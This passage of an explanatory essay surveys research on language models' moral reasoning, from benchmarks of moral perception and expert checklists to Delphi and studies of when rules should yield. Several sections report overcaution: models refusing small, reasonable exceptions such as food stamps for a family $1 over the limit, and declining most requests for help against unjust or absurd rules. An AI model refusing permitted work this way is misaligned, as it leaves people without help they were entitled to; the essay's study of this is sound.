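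The researchers then recruited 590 other people as assessors. Each saw pairs of answers and chose the better one on each of the five tasks, without giving their own verdict on the story. A statistical model turned these choices into a score for each system, with the human answers set at zero. A score of 0.33, for example, means an estimated 58% chance that an assessor would prefer that system's answer to the human one.

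On the published stories, no model did significantly worse than the lay people on any task. Four of the six did significantly better at identifying relevant features, three at weighting them and four at naming missing information. Only GPT-4o did significantly better at giving reasons, and only Llama 3.3 at reaching a clear conclusion. The human answers were better than typical ones because the researchers kept only the best of the four to six answers to each story.

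For the second experiment, they selected 30 narratives from an unpublished collection of 351. GPT-4o rewrote them to remove morally loaded language and bury the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, and a moral philosopher chose the best 12. In one story, a volunteer for a cat rescue visits the home of a family that wants to adopt. It has been raining, and he can hear a train and some dogs. Boxes and bags cover the floor. The family's three children are thin, wear threadbare clothes and try to hug him. He reports that the home is unsuitable for a cat, and his boss tells him not to mention what he saw to anyone else. A good adviser would presumably worry more about the children than the cat, but the story contains no explicit statement that the children are in danger.

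Professional philosophers also responded to these stories, and 586 new assessors compared the answers. The table shows the significant scores for identifying relevant features, converted to percentages. Where the percentage is below 50%, assessors tended to prefer the human answer.

| Model | Chance of beating the lay answer, published stories | Chance of beating the lay answer, new stories |
|---|---|---|
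| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash were also significantly worse than lay people at weighting the features. None of the systems differed significantly from lay people in giving reasons or reaching conclusions. Gemini 1.5 Flash missed relevant features but did notably well at naming further information to look for.

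Kilov and colleagues infer that the usual tests overestimate models' moral reasoning because they spare models the hardest part, which is noticing what matters. The results support this, but less decisively than the reversal suggests, because the new stories differed from the old ones in several ways. They included irrelevant details, lacked moral vocabulary and, unlike the published stories, could not have been in the models' training data. A model that had memorised discussions of the dying wife would have lost that advantage even if the new stories had no irrelevant details. To isolate the effect of those details, researchers would need to give models the same new stories with and without them.

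There is also some doubt about what the assessors were measuring. They did not rate the philosophers significantly above the lay people on any task. Perhaps training in ethics doesn't help people notice what matters in everyday life, as Aristotle would have expected, or perhaps the assessors could not recognise a more perceptive answer. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that differences in style may also have influenced the assessors. The stories are about relationships between individuals, and the researchers deliberately left out the legal and institutional questions that a benefits office has to deal with.

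All six models have been superseded, and much more capable ones were already available when Kilov and colleagues published the study in conference proceedings in July 2026. Its scores therefore don't show what current models overlook, though the method would work equally well on them. Even a cluttered story, however, is easier than a visit in person, because the writer has already noticed the details that matter. Whoever wrote about the cat rescue had noticed that the children were thin and included that in the story.

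### Checklists written by philosophers and by models

A larger test replaces the assessors' preferences with detailed checklists. In *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 moral dilemmas and had 53 experts in moral philosophy write down what good reasoning about each should include or avoid. The experts wrote 23,018 criteria, at least 20 for each dilemma, and a second expert reviewed every list. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A language model then judges which criteria an answer meets.

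Chiu and colleagues applied the checklists to the reasoning that 14 models wrote out before answering. The models satisfied 72% to 86% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 32% to 69% of those about identifying relevant considerations and 27% to 65% of those about explaining how those considerations bear on one another. A model's results on popular tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge did not predict how well it did on the checklists. Larger models did not reliably beat smaller ones from the same company, perhaps because the smaller ones spelled out more steps and so met more criteria.

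These scores look less poor when compared with those of philosophers. To check the scoring, Chiu and colleagues asked a few experts to write answers of about 500 words to 30 of the dilemmas. The formula was meant to give full marks only to an answer that does everything right. The answers that were meant to be good averaged 0.53 when they argued for one conclusion and 0.55 when they argued for the other. So a philosopher's best effort can still leave out much of what another philosopher put on the list.

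Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the comparison was unfair to the models. Lazar also co-wrote the study with the cluttered stories, but this paper is considerably more optimistic. The experts had written checklists, whereas the models had written essays, and a good essay doesn't try to mention everything. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write checklists too, and the same judge decided how many of the experts' points appeared in them. The table shows the results for 100 cases, next to the scores for the models' ordinary answers.

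| Model | Experts' points covered in the model's checklist (%) | Score of its open answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

The three leading models covered 83.6% to 89.0% of what the philosophers thought relevant, whereas the models' open answers scored about 70. Zhu and Lazar conclude that the models can identify most of what matters and that the original test failed to elicit this ability.

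The bottom row makes this harder to interpret. Llama 3.2 3B is tiny by current standards, with only about 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It still covered 81.2% of the experts' points, within eight percentage points of the best model. Llama 3.1 8B, not much bigger, beat Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhu and Lazar take this as evidence that even small models have enough moral knowledge to identify most of the relevant considerations.

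It may instead be evidence that covering a checklist is easy. Suppose a philosopher's list for the $151 family includes the point that they may run out of food during the 45-day wait. A model could write "considers the effects of delay on the people involved" without using any detail of the family's situation. If the judge accepts that as the same point, a stock list of stakeholders, consequences, duties and alternatives will score well on almost any dilemma. Scoring each model's checklist against the philosophers' list for a different case would test this. If the checklist still covered 70% of the points, most of the 81.2% would not depend on noticing what matters in the particular case.

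The open answers separate the models better than the checklists do. The smallest model is about 8 points behind Claude Opus 4.6 on checklists but more than 16 behind on open answers, so it can apparently list considerations much better than it can use them. Listing them isn't enough for the counsellor, who has to use them to write a decision about one family.

Zhu and Lazar also looked for points that appeared only in the models' checklists or only in the experts'. They compared 11 models with the experts on 100 cases, chosen because the experts' lists seemed to have the most unique points. Even so, they counted 5,748 points found only in the models' lists, 2.26 times the 2,542 found only in the experts'. But 2,559 of the models' unique points came under "practical wisdom or framing", which includes balanced presentation, practical steps and connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. Another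 829 were about uncertainty and the limits of one's perspective. Excluding both categories from both sides reduces the models' lead to 2,360 against 1,715. The experts had slightly more unique points about consequences, harms and benefits, 917 against 878, and were more likely to mention effects specific to the case, such as effects on someone's career or relationships. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that philosophers may dispute whether advice about how to reason counts as a moral consideration at all.

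Their last finding is that the models' scores depended on how the philosophers' criteria were worded. Chiu and colleagues had instructed the philosophers to write criteria that most good answers would meet, and not to tie them to one line of argument. GPT-5.4 flagged many of the 11,450 criteria in the public half of the test as breaking this instruction, often because they bundled several demands together. It proposed more general versions, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed, and the two models changed 44% of the criteria. When the same answers from 13 models were scored against the revised criteria, the average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

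Some of the original criteria probably were unfair, since an answer shouldn't fail for making a good point in different words. But the experts were also supposed to make their criteria specific to the dilemma, and making a criterion more general can remove the detail that a perceptive judge would have noticed in that case. The scores after rewriting suggest that this happened. Gemma 3 4B, another very small model, scored 89.0, less than a point behind GPT-5.4 and almost five points ahead of the much larger Claude Sonnet 4. It seems more likely that the criteria had become too easy to tell these models apart than that models of such different ability reason about moral questions equally well.

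Zhu and Lazar limit their claim to structured dilemmas that require a model to set out an explicit moral analysis. They accept that a model could write excellent checklists and still fail when it has to work out for itself what matters. They cite Shaw and colleagues (2026), who found that incidental emotional details could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity. A benefits office is full of such details. The family on $151 may be rude or charming, and a child may be crying in the next booth, while the only sign of the family's newborn is a line in the notes about the mother getting up every three hours.

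## Learning from people's answers when a rule should give way

If an office cannot write down everything a good counsellor notices, it could instead collect her decisions and hope that a program will find the pattern Jackson, Pettit and Smith thought must be there. Researchers first tried this with moral questions of every kind, and later with cases like the $151 family's, in which most people think a sound rule should give way.

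### How Delphi learned its verdicts

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) introduced Delphi, the best-known early attempt, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021. A user types a short description of an action, such as "killing a bear", and Delphi returns a verdict, such as "it's wrong". In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe taking a language model that already had some training in common-sense questions and training it further on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. Most of the judges were educated white Americans doing small paid tasks online. According to Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, much of the text they judged came from Reddit, including a forum where people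 ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel.

Training of this kind adjusts the model to give a high probability to whatever judgement a person actually gave. Talat and colleagues write the quantity that it minimises as

Loss = −Σ log p(jₙ | sₙ)

Here sₙ is the description of situation *n*, jₙ is someone's judgement of it, and p(jₙ | sₙ) is the probability the model assigns to that judgement. Suppose five people judge the $151 family and four of them say the office should pay. If the model gives "pay" a probability of 0.5, its loss on these five answers is 3.47 (using natural logarithms). At 0.95 the loss is 3.20. The loss is lowest, at 2.50, when the probability is 0.8, the share of people who said "pay". A model that learned perfectly from these answers would therefore reproduce the 80/20 split, and if it had to give a single verdict, it would normally give the majority's.

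Delphi learned to make some exceptions. It labels killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child "okay", and killing one to please a child wrong again. When Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi on judgements kept out of its training, it matched the human answer 92.8% of the time. GPT-4, a general-purpose model, scored 79.5% without seeing any examples of the judges' answers. GPT-3, an older model, scored 60.2% without examples and 82.8% with some in its prompt, overtaking GPT-4. Part of Delphi's lead therefore probably comes from having learned how these judges tend to answer.

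The kind of example also mattered. Jiang and colleagues trained one version only on simple actions such as "speaking", and another on a mixture that included qualified ones such as "speaking loudly in a library". The second version had a seventh as many examples but was more accurate, at 89.7% against 87.1%. A program seems to learn more easily how circumstances change a verdict if some of its examples show such changes.

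Delphi was less reliable when judging unlawful actions, according to its creators. They are quoted in Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* as saying that being in a hurry should never make it acceptable to run a red light. Visitors to the website soon found other strange verdicts. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi considered it okay to spend $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children, but wasteful to spend $15 billion. Visitors also got it to produce racist and sexist statements. The institute added a disclaimer within days, and soon made visitors tick three boxes before asking anything.

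### Whether predicting a verdict means giving one

Talat and colleagues think such a program would be "unsafe at any accuracy". They published an earlier version of this argument in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a month after Delphi's launch. They argue that, at best, the program mimics the people who supplied its data, at the time they supplied it. An average of people's opinions is no substitute for ethics, which develops as people debate accepted norms and reject some. For example, a program trained on slave owners' opinions might have predicted those opinions very accurately, and its answers would have endorsed slavery.

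Delphi's creators had presented it as a description of people's moral views, but it outputs "it's wrong" rather than "most people think it's wrong". Talat and colleagues argue that this makes it a source of norms, and add that nobody can hold it responsible for its verdicts.

Talat and colleagues also criticise the data. Delphi labels drinking soy milk "bad" if you are allergic to soy, which is unwise but not immoral. A line of text also leaves out most of a situation. They cite an experiment in which people chose differently when they faced a moral dilemma in virtual reality than when they read about it.

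Jiang and colleagues concede much of this in their 2025 paper. They describe Delphi as a system for predicting the judgements of US participants, and say that publishing those judgements doesn't necessarily mean endorsing them. They accept that a program trained on a crowd's answers will absorb the crowd's prejudices, and propose to correct them with principles imposed from above. The idea comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who suggested in 1951 looking for patterns in people's judgements of particular cases. He later argued that ethical theory has to "work from both ends", sometimes revising a principle to fit people's judgements and sometimes rejecting a popular judgement as unjust. Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi supplies only the judgements. They also argue that researchers have less scope to impose their own values when a system learns from many people's answers than when they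 write the rules themselves.

Part of the disagreement would disappear if Delphi printed "most American respondents would call this wrong". That is a forecast about people, and anyone could check it with a survey, although the result might depend on whether respondents had to judge a case or only describe it. The benefits office might find such forecasts useful, for instance to learn how the public would react if the office refused the family on $151. But the counsellor would still have to decide whether the public was right. Principles imposed from above could help with that, but someone has to choose them, and a larger survey wouldn't settle which ones to choose.

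### When people accept an exception

The Norm Bank covers a huge range of actions but says little about any one of them. Psychologists have instead varied a single case many times to see which changes lead people to accept an exception. *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) describes several such studies, including one by Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues about jumping a queue. Its 403 participants read about people who wanted to go first at a deli, in an airport, in a classroom or outside a bathroom. The researchers varied how long each person would delay the others, how badly off the person would be if they had to wait, and whether going first would defeat the purpose of queuing.

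Jin and colleagues suggest that the purpose of queuing is to share out a service in an orderly way that treats everyone's claim as equal. A customer who waited her turn and received the wrong order can return to the front without defeating that purpose, because she has already waited. Need also matters, as about 88% of respondents would let a diabetic who urgently needed sugar order without queuing, but fewer than 5% would let a traveller go to the front because his flight left in three hours.

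Levine and others also asked 360 people about Hank, whom a stranger asks to damage a neighbour's property. Only 3% thought Hank could break all the neighbour's windows for $100, but 87% thought he could paint over a mural by the neighbour's daughter if the stranger would otherwise kill his son.

A third study used a rule new to participants, which banned children at a summer camp from "cannonballing" (jumping into the pool curled up in a ball). Some participants read that the splashes would ruin artwork beside the pool, and others that the noise would distract an art class. Of those who read about the artwork, 32% would allow an exception for a girl who jumped quietly but made a big splash. Of those who read about the noise, 70% would let a child jump in to escape a bee.

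Jin and colleagues summarise the reasoning behind such answers in three steps: work out what the rule is for, ask whether this breach would defeat that purpose, and consider what else is at stake for everyone affected. For the $151 family, the first two steps give a mixed answer, because paying would serve the limit's purpose of quick relief but work against its other purpose of equal treatment.

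Another familiar test is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. If every diabetic in urgent need went first, the queue would hardly slow down. But if everyone whose flight left within three hours went first, much of an airport queue would try to move to the front. The test is harder to apply in the benefits office, because it is unclear whether "the same" means paying every family on $151, which the office could probably afford, or also paying families on $152, $153 and so on.

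### An early test of exceptions

Jin and colleagues turned these studies into a test called MoralExceptQA. It has 148 short cases about queues, property and the pool, and a program has to predict whether most people would accept breaking the rule. Most people would keep to the rule in 60.8% of the cases, so a program that always predicted "no" would score 60.8%.

Delphi scored 61.3%, and InstructGPT, then one of the best general-purpose models, scored 64.4%. Jin and colleagues raised InstructGPT's score to 66.1% by first prompting it with questions about the rule's purpose and about who would gain or lose. In nearly all of their mistakes, Delphi and InstructGPT applied the rule where people made an exception. 79% of InstructGPT's explanations quoted the rule without mentioning the new circumstances. InstructGPT was also little better than chance at classifying whether an action fitted a rule's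 purpose.

These models are long obsolete, but the gap between Delphi's 92.8% and its 61.3% is still a useful warning that a program can predict people's answers to ordinary questions very well and yet be almost useless when someone varies one rule in unfamiliar ways.

### One dollar over the limit and one cent over budget

DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues asked people to decide whether to allow an exception, rather than predict what others would allow. They wrote ten scenarios, each with a policy and someone who falls outside it, and made six versions of each. In the welfare scenario, the family's income was $151, $176, $201, $226, $251 or $400. In December 2024, 303 Americans decided one randomly chosen version of each scenario and explained their answers.

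Most people made an exception for small breaches. Of those asked about each case, 79.1% gave food stamps to the family on $151, 92.3% would buy flour for a friend's birthday cake at one cent over the friend's $10 limit, and 83.3% would drive through a red light to reach someone who had fainted on the pavement. People were stricter about larger breaches. If a pizza shop delivered only within 10 miles, 59.6% would accept an order from 10.01 miles away, but 90.6% would refuse one from 25 miles. Only about 50 people answered each version, so the 79.1% figure has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

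DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues gave the same scenarios to 13 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The models mostly refused, however small the breach. With each company's models pooled, OpenAI's refused significantly more often than people in all 60 versions of the scenarios, Anthropic's in all but two, Meta's in all but five and Google's in all but twelve.

Telling the models to use a particular ethical theory made little difference. When GPT-4o had to reason as a consequentialist about the flour, it argued that paying the extra cent might upset the friend. As a virtue ethicist, it argued that an honest and trustworthy person would respect the friend's limit. It always refused, whichever theory it used. When a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, was asked to reason step by step, its average gap from the human refusal rate fell only slightly, from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points.

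### Training on answers and training on reasons

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small set of examples, did work. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on the participants' responses to one scenario at a time. They trained some versions on the "yes" or "no" answers alone, and others on the answers and the participants' explanations. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between the model's refusal rate and the human one.

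| Model | Before fine-tuning | After yes-or-no answers | After explanations | After explanations, on new scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.6 | 29.3 | 15.9 | 23.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.4 | 16.2 | 21.9 | 15.8 |

Training on fifty explanations improved GPT-4o far more than training on 303 bare answers, and some of the improvement carried over to scenarios the model hadn't trained on. For instance, a version trained only on the flour scenario could become more lenient about a student's late essay. To check whether the models had merely learned to refuse less often, the researchers shuffled the six levels of severity into all 720 possible orders. The result indicated that the models' refusals followed the severity of the breach, as people's did.

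A gap of zero is out of reach, because even a second group of 50 people would differ from the first by several points by chance. The GPT-4o figures are also not quite comparable, because OpenAI's system rejected many of the training files. The 42.6 covers all ten scenarios, but the 29.3 covers only four and the 15.9 only five.

Gemini ended up closer to people after training on bare answers than after training on explanations, which weakens DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues' conclusion that models need to learn how people decide and not only what they decide. The Gemini comparison is the fairer one because Google's system accepted all ten scenarios and all 303 responses in both forms. On the scenarios Gemini had trained on, explanations worked slightly worse than bare answers.

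The difference may arise because explanations contain more text to learn from. The training responses with explanations averaged about 18 words each, so fifty of them contain about 900 words, while 303 bare answers contain only 303. GPT-4o may have benefited from the extra words without learning to reason as the participants did. Researchers could test this by training a model on the right answers paired with explanations taken from other scenarios. If it improved just as much, the improvement would not depend on the content of the reasons.

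Gemini's last figure is also odd, since one would expect a model to do worse on new scenarios than on the ones it was trained on. Combining the answers of ten separately trained versions may have evened out some of their individual errors.

### Refusing to help people break bad rules

Later models can be just as strict when a rule is bad. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested models with 1,290 requests, written by Gemini 3 Pro, from users who wanted help getting round a rule. Some of the rules came from someone with no authority to make them, some were unjust or absurd, and some were being applied unfairly. Others were sound, but the user had a good reason to break them. One user is a journalist living under authoritarian censorship. The set also included requests for help evading perfectly good rules. Automated checks removed cases in which a reasonable person might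 defend the rule.

GPT-5.4 classified answers collected from 18 model versions. Across 19,430 answers to requests that deserved help, the models failed to give it 75.4% of the time. This figure includes outright refusals and answers that offered sympathy or suggested legal routes without helping the user do what they had asked. The models helped people evade good rules only 4.2% of the time, so they distinguished between good and bad rules to some extent. Among requests that deserved help, they helped least often, 22.7% of the time, when the rule was sound but the user had a good reason for an exception, which is the group closest to the $151 family.

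Many of the requests involved subjects such as computer security, where help could be dangerous whether or not the rule was justified. When the researchers excluded those requests, the models still declined 59.6% of the time.

More surprisingly, 57.5% of the answers discussed whether the rule deserved to be followed, but most of these didn't help. Pattison and colleagues infer that the models often recognise a rule's defect and refuse anyway. That is probably true of some answers, but the figure overstates how often it happens. An answer counted as discussing the defect if it treated the question as open, even if it went on to defend the rule. Two people who checked a sample also identified such discussion less often than GPT-5.4 did.

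Making the models more willing to help would not be enough. Grok-4 helped with 58.0% of the requests that deserved help, but also with 33.5% of those that didn't. The GPT-5.4 models helped with at most 10.8% of the deserving requests. Claude and Gemini models were best at telling deserving requests from undeserving ones, but none of the 18 versions often helped against bad rules while rarely helping against good ones.

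The study couldn't fully test another defence of refusing, which is that in practice a chatbot has only the user's side of the story. The researchers made sure that a careful reader could tell from each request that breaking the rule was justified. But a real tenant may say that his landlord changed a rule retroactively, and the lease may show that he is wrong. Directing him to a tenants' association might then be the best answer, but it would count towards the 75.4%. Still, always assuming the user is wrong leaves people with real grievances worse off.

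### Strict, but still open to persuasion

Sauter and Schirmer (March 2026) found in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* that a few extra words could push models towards breaking rules, which seems at first to contradict all this. They took 302 dilemmas, such as whether to kill the leader of a gang to save hostages, and altered each in up to three ways. One alteration spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule, another added vivid details of suffering, such as terrified screams, and the third replaced strangers with people close to the decision-maker, so that the hostages became "your family".

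Before any alteration, 19 of the 22 models usually followed the rule. The alterations typically raised the probability of breaking it by 5 to 15 percentage points. The size of the shift didn't depend on how strict the model was initially.

These results are compatible because a model can rarely break a rule and still break it more often in some contexts. Suppose a model breaks a rule 10% of the time, and a description of a hungry child raises this to 20%. Sauter and Schirmer would correctly report that context had moved the model towards breaking the rule. Pattison and colleagues would also be correct to call the model strict, since it would still refuse 80% of the time. Sauter and Schirmer also found that newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic were both stricter and less sensitive to context than older ones, which is consistent with GPT-5.4's low rates of help.

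The tasks differ as well. Choosing what to do in a story carries no risk for a model. Making an exception to an employer's policy means departing from an instruction, and helping a user evade a rule can look like the misuse that companies train models to refuse. A model might reasonably be more cautious in the last two cases.

Sensitivity to context is only good if the model responds to the right things. In a survey of 132 people, Sauter and Schirmer found that the alterations shifted human judgements by similar amounts, 8 to 12 points. People responded most when the story involved someone close to them, whereas most models responded most to a stated benefit. Models that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily respond to the same alterations.

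It isn't clear that a benefits office should want either pattern. A counsellor who pays a family because they are her cousins is judging badly, even if most people would be tempted to do the same. The screams and the stated benefits were also not meant to change the facts of each dilemma, so a perfect judge might have given the same answers with or without them.

Developers may be able to adjust this sensitivity. Sauter and Schirmer compared the internal activity of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the original and altered dilemmas. By adding or subtracting the difference while the model ran, they made it more or less responsive to context, though its scores on tests of other abilities fell by 1 to 3 points. They suggest that a legal system might need less sensitivity and a personal assistant more. They leave open how much sensitivity is right, which their method doesn't determine.

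### When the rule should hold

DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues accept that strictness is sometimes better, such as when exceptions have serious legal consequences or affect a wider population. They think their scenarios mostly call for flexibility because the people dealing with the model bear the consequences. That is true in the flour scenario, but much less so in the food stamps one. If the office has a fixed budget, paying the family on $151 may delay help for a family on $90 that applies tomorrow. In other scenarios, the university and the bank also have applicants who met the requirement, and there are people who didn't apply because they knew they didn't meet it.

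Asking what would happen if everyone did the same also means something new when a program makes the decision. If one counsellor pays a family on $151, the limit remains $150 for everybody else. But if every office used the same model and it always paid at $151, the limit would in effect be $151, and applicants would soon find out. Mistaken strictness would also do more harm, because a refused family could not try a more lenient office in the next town.

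Strictness makes most sense when the model can't check what people tell it, when people can easily arrange to fall just inside an exception, or when a wrong payment is harder to correct than a wrong refusal. The $151 family meets few of these conditions, since their income is on file and only slightly over the limit. If the office pays them by mistake, it loses some food stamps, but a mistaken refusal may leave the family without proper meals for weeks.

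The experiment also left out what may be the best response, which is to check with someone first. Participants and models had to answer yes or no, but a real counsellor can ask her supervisor. GPT-4o refused to buy the flour but proposed telling the friend about the price. If the friend answers her phone, that is sensible and shouldn't count as the same mistake as leaving her without a cake.

### What agreement with the majority measures

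These human baselines all come from ordinary people, most of them Americans, who would never face the consequences of their decisions. The participants who paid the family didn't know the office's budget or how many other families were waiting. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues acknowledge that professionals might follow the policy more closely. The fifth of participants who refused may have had better reasons than the majority. Agreement with the public is still some evidence of good judgement, especially when a large majority gives the same answer. If 92.3% of people would spend the extra cent and a model doesn't, the model has probably misinterpreted what the friend wanted.

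A refusal rate is also a strange target for a single decision-maker. The refusal rate of about 21% for the $151 family reflects disagreement among participants. A model could match it by refusing 21% of such families at random, but that would be worse than paying them all or refusing them all. When DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues turned off the randomness in their fine-tuned models' answers, the models generally treated identical cases alike. They then no longer matched the spread of human opinion, but we would want that consistency from an office that is supposed to be fair.

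The crowd's answers were also inconsistent. The researchers had expected people to refuse less often as the breach got smaller, but people refused the family on $201 more often than the family on $226, and an essay half an hour late more often than one six and a half hours late. Different people answered each version, so chance may explain both results. But a program that copied these answers would pay the richer family more readily than the poorer one.

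The pool study suggests a better test, because it changed the purpose of the rule as well as the details of the breach. Researchers could tell one group of models that the $150 limit is a round number chosen for convenience, and another group that the fund holds exactly enough for the families below the limit. The family, its income and the 45-day wait would stay the same. A model that gave the same answer in both cases would have failed to account for the reason for the limit, which matters most, even if it agreed with 79.1% of the public.

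## Whether right answers amount to moral knowledge

Suppose a program did take account of why the office has a limit, and changed its answer about the family on $151 when that reason changed. Its verdicts would be reliable, at least in cases like these. Philosophers distinguish reliability from three other things a good counsellor has. She knows her verdict is true, which means that she believes it and isn't right by luck. She understands why it is true. And she pays the family for the reasons that make paying right, whether or not an inspector is present.

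### Being told the answer

A new counsellor doesn't know whether to pay the family on $151, so she asks a supervisor whose judgement is excellent. He tells her to pay them but doesn't explain why. If she has good reason to trust him, she now knows that she should pay. But she could not explain the decision to the family on $152, or say whether it would change if the fund were nearly empty.

In 2009, the philosopher Alison Hills argued that someone in this position lacks moral understanding. On her account, a person who understands why a verdict is true has six abilities. She can:

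1. follow someone else's explanation of why it is true
2. explain it in her own words
3. draw the verdict from the reason for it
4. draw the right verdict about a similar case from a similar reason
5. give the right reason when she has only the verdict
6. give the right reason for a verdict about a similar case

The supervisor could add that the limit exists to reach people who cannot wait 45 days, but that would not be enough. The counsellor would then know why she should pay this family and still might not know what to do if a family on $155 had savings that would last until summer.

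Philosophers disagree about whether there is anything wrong with relying on moral testimony, or believing a moral claim because someone else has made it. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) discusses several possible objections: there may be no moral knowledge to pass on, testimony may be unable to transmit it, people may have a duty to seek understanding for themselves, or they may damage their characters by deferring to others. Robert Hopkins, quoted in *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, allows that testimony can provide moral knowledge but suggests that some further norm may make relying on that testimony illegitimate.

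A blog post, *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), accepts that testimony gives people knowledge at best, but replies that this makes relying on it less than ideal, not bad. That seems right for the new counsellor. If she ignored her supervisor to work out the answer herself and got it wrong, the family would go hungry. But she still has something to aim for. Hills, in a passage quoted in Altepeter's *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass*, says a virtuous person is "her own moral compass", while others merely have access to one. An office that consulted an excellent program would have access to a compass in this sense.

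A language model is an extreme case of learning from testimony, because almost everything it has learned about right and wrong comes from what other people wrote. It might still acquire moral understanding as well as moral knowledge. The new counsellor lacks understanding because she received only two words, whereas a model's training text also contains explanations, objections and comparisons between cases. Students acquire moral understanding partly by reading such things. Models can easily explain a verdict in fresh words. They have been weaker at applying a reason to an unfamiliar case, as when InstructGPT kept quoting the queuing rule without mentioning the new circumstances. On Hills's account, then, we can largely settle whether a model understands by testing its abilities.

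It is also unclear whether a model has moral knowledge. The counsellor picked a supervisor she had reason to trust, whereas a model first learns to predict both good and bad advice, and its developers then train it to give the kind they prefer. If trained on other text, it might have learned to defend slavery just as readily. A child brought up by slave owners might learn to defend it too, and we don't usually think this prevents other people from knowing that slavery is wrong. It probably matters more whether the learner can use some of what it has learned to correct the rest.

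In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Paulina Sliwa offers a simpler account than Hills's. She thinks moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's list cannot explain why first-hand experience contributes to it. A counsellor who once waited 45 days for food stamps may understand what a refusal means better than a colleague who would explain it in the same words. Programs have no such experience, which is a serious obstacle if experience is part of moral understanding, but less so if it is only the way people usually acquire it.

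### Authority and remorse

Some philosophers think that a machine must lack one or more of these things, however well it is trained. Their opponents are often functionalists, who hold that something is a belief or a reason because of the role it plays, such as responding to certain information and leading to certain behaviour. Neurons and circuits could in principle play the same role.

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) imagines a man called Adam whose father is in a coma. If the doctors stop treating him, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. If they do everything they can, he will probably live for another ten years in worse health. Adam is torn until a friend tells him about an app, trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, that gives the advice a panel of experts would give. He follows its advice and sleeps well that night.

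Sparrow thinks Adam is foolish, though we would not say this of someone who used an app to calculate mortgage payments or trusted a mechanic about a noise in his car. Anyone can do another person's mortgage calculation, but a moral decision belongs to the person who faces it. If Adam regrets his choice, the remorse will be his and not the app's. Following the philosopher Raimond Gaita, Sparrow adds that the weight of moral advice depends on who gives it. The same sentence may be profound when it comes from someone who has lived through a similar loss, and banal when printed on a tea towel. A machine has no life experience to give its words weight, and no face or voice that could show whether it is serious. Sparrow concludes that machines can be neither wise nor foolish, and can offer advice only in the way a book does.

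The app's answer may still be right. Sparrow even stipulates that it matches the experts' answer, although he denies that ethical expertise exists. But he thinks machines lack moral authority and the capacity for remorse.

Adam would have been just as shallow if he had phoned a wise uncle, followed his advice without thinking and slept well. The example shows more about Adam than about the app. A functionalist can add that we care about an adviser's life because it is evidence of good judgement, and that a long record of good advice on new cases would be evidence too. Sparrow says nobody can calculate reliability in moral matters. But he also holds that moral questions have right and wrong answers, and if people can sometimes recognise the right ones, they can keep at least a rough record of how often an adviser gives them.

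Remorse is harder for the functionalist. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that a useful military robot would need to interpret people's blame and respond to it properly, since any robot will sometimes make mistakes. A program that had wrongly refused a family might likewise acknowledge the mistake, try to make up for it and treat similar families differently from then on, which is much of what remorse leads people to do. Sparrow would call this a semblance of remorse, because he thinks no amount of output could remove our uncertainty about what lies behind it. Testing the program's verdicts could not settle this disagreement.

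Sparrow's argument also applies better to a son's decision than to an official's. The family on $151 is entitled to the same treatment whichever counsellor handles its case, so the counsellor's life history shouldn't affect the result. Someone must still be responsible for a wrong refusal, and in Sparrow's view that will be the program's designers or users.

### Reasons and powers

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, make two objections to weapons that choose their own targets. The first is that no robot could replicate human moral judgement, because a list of rules can't capture it. This casts doubt on the robot's verdicts, but it is a weaker objection to systems that learn from examples. The second is that even if a robot's decisions were as good as a human's or better, they would still be morally deficient, because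 the robot could not make them for the right reasons.

People judge one another partly by their motives. If one counsellor pays the family out of concern for them and another pays to annoy her supervisor, most of us think less of the second, even though the family receives the same food.

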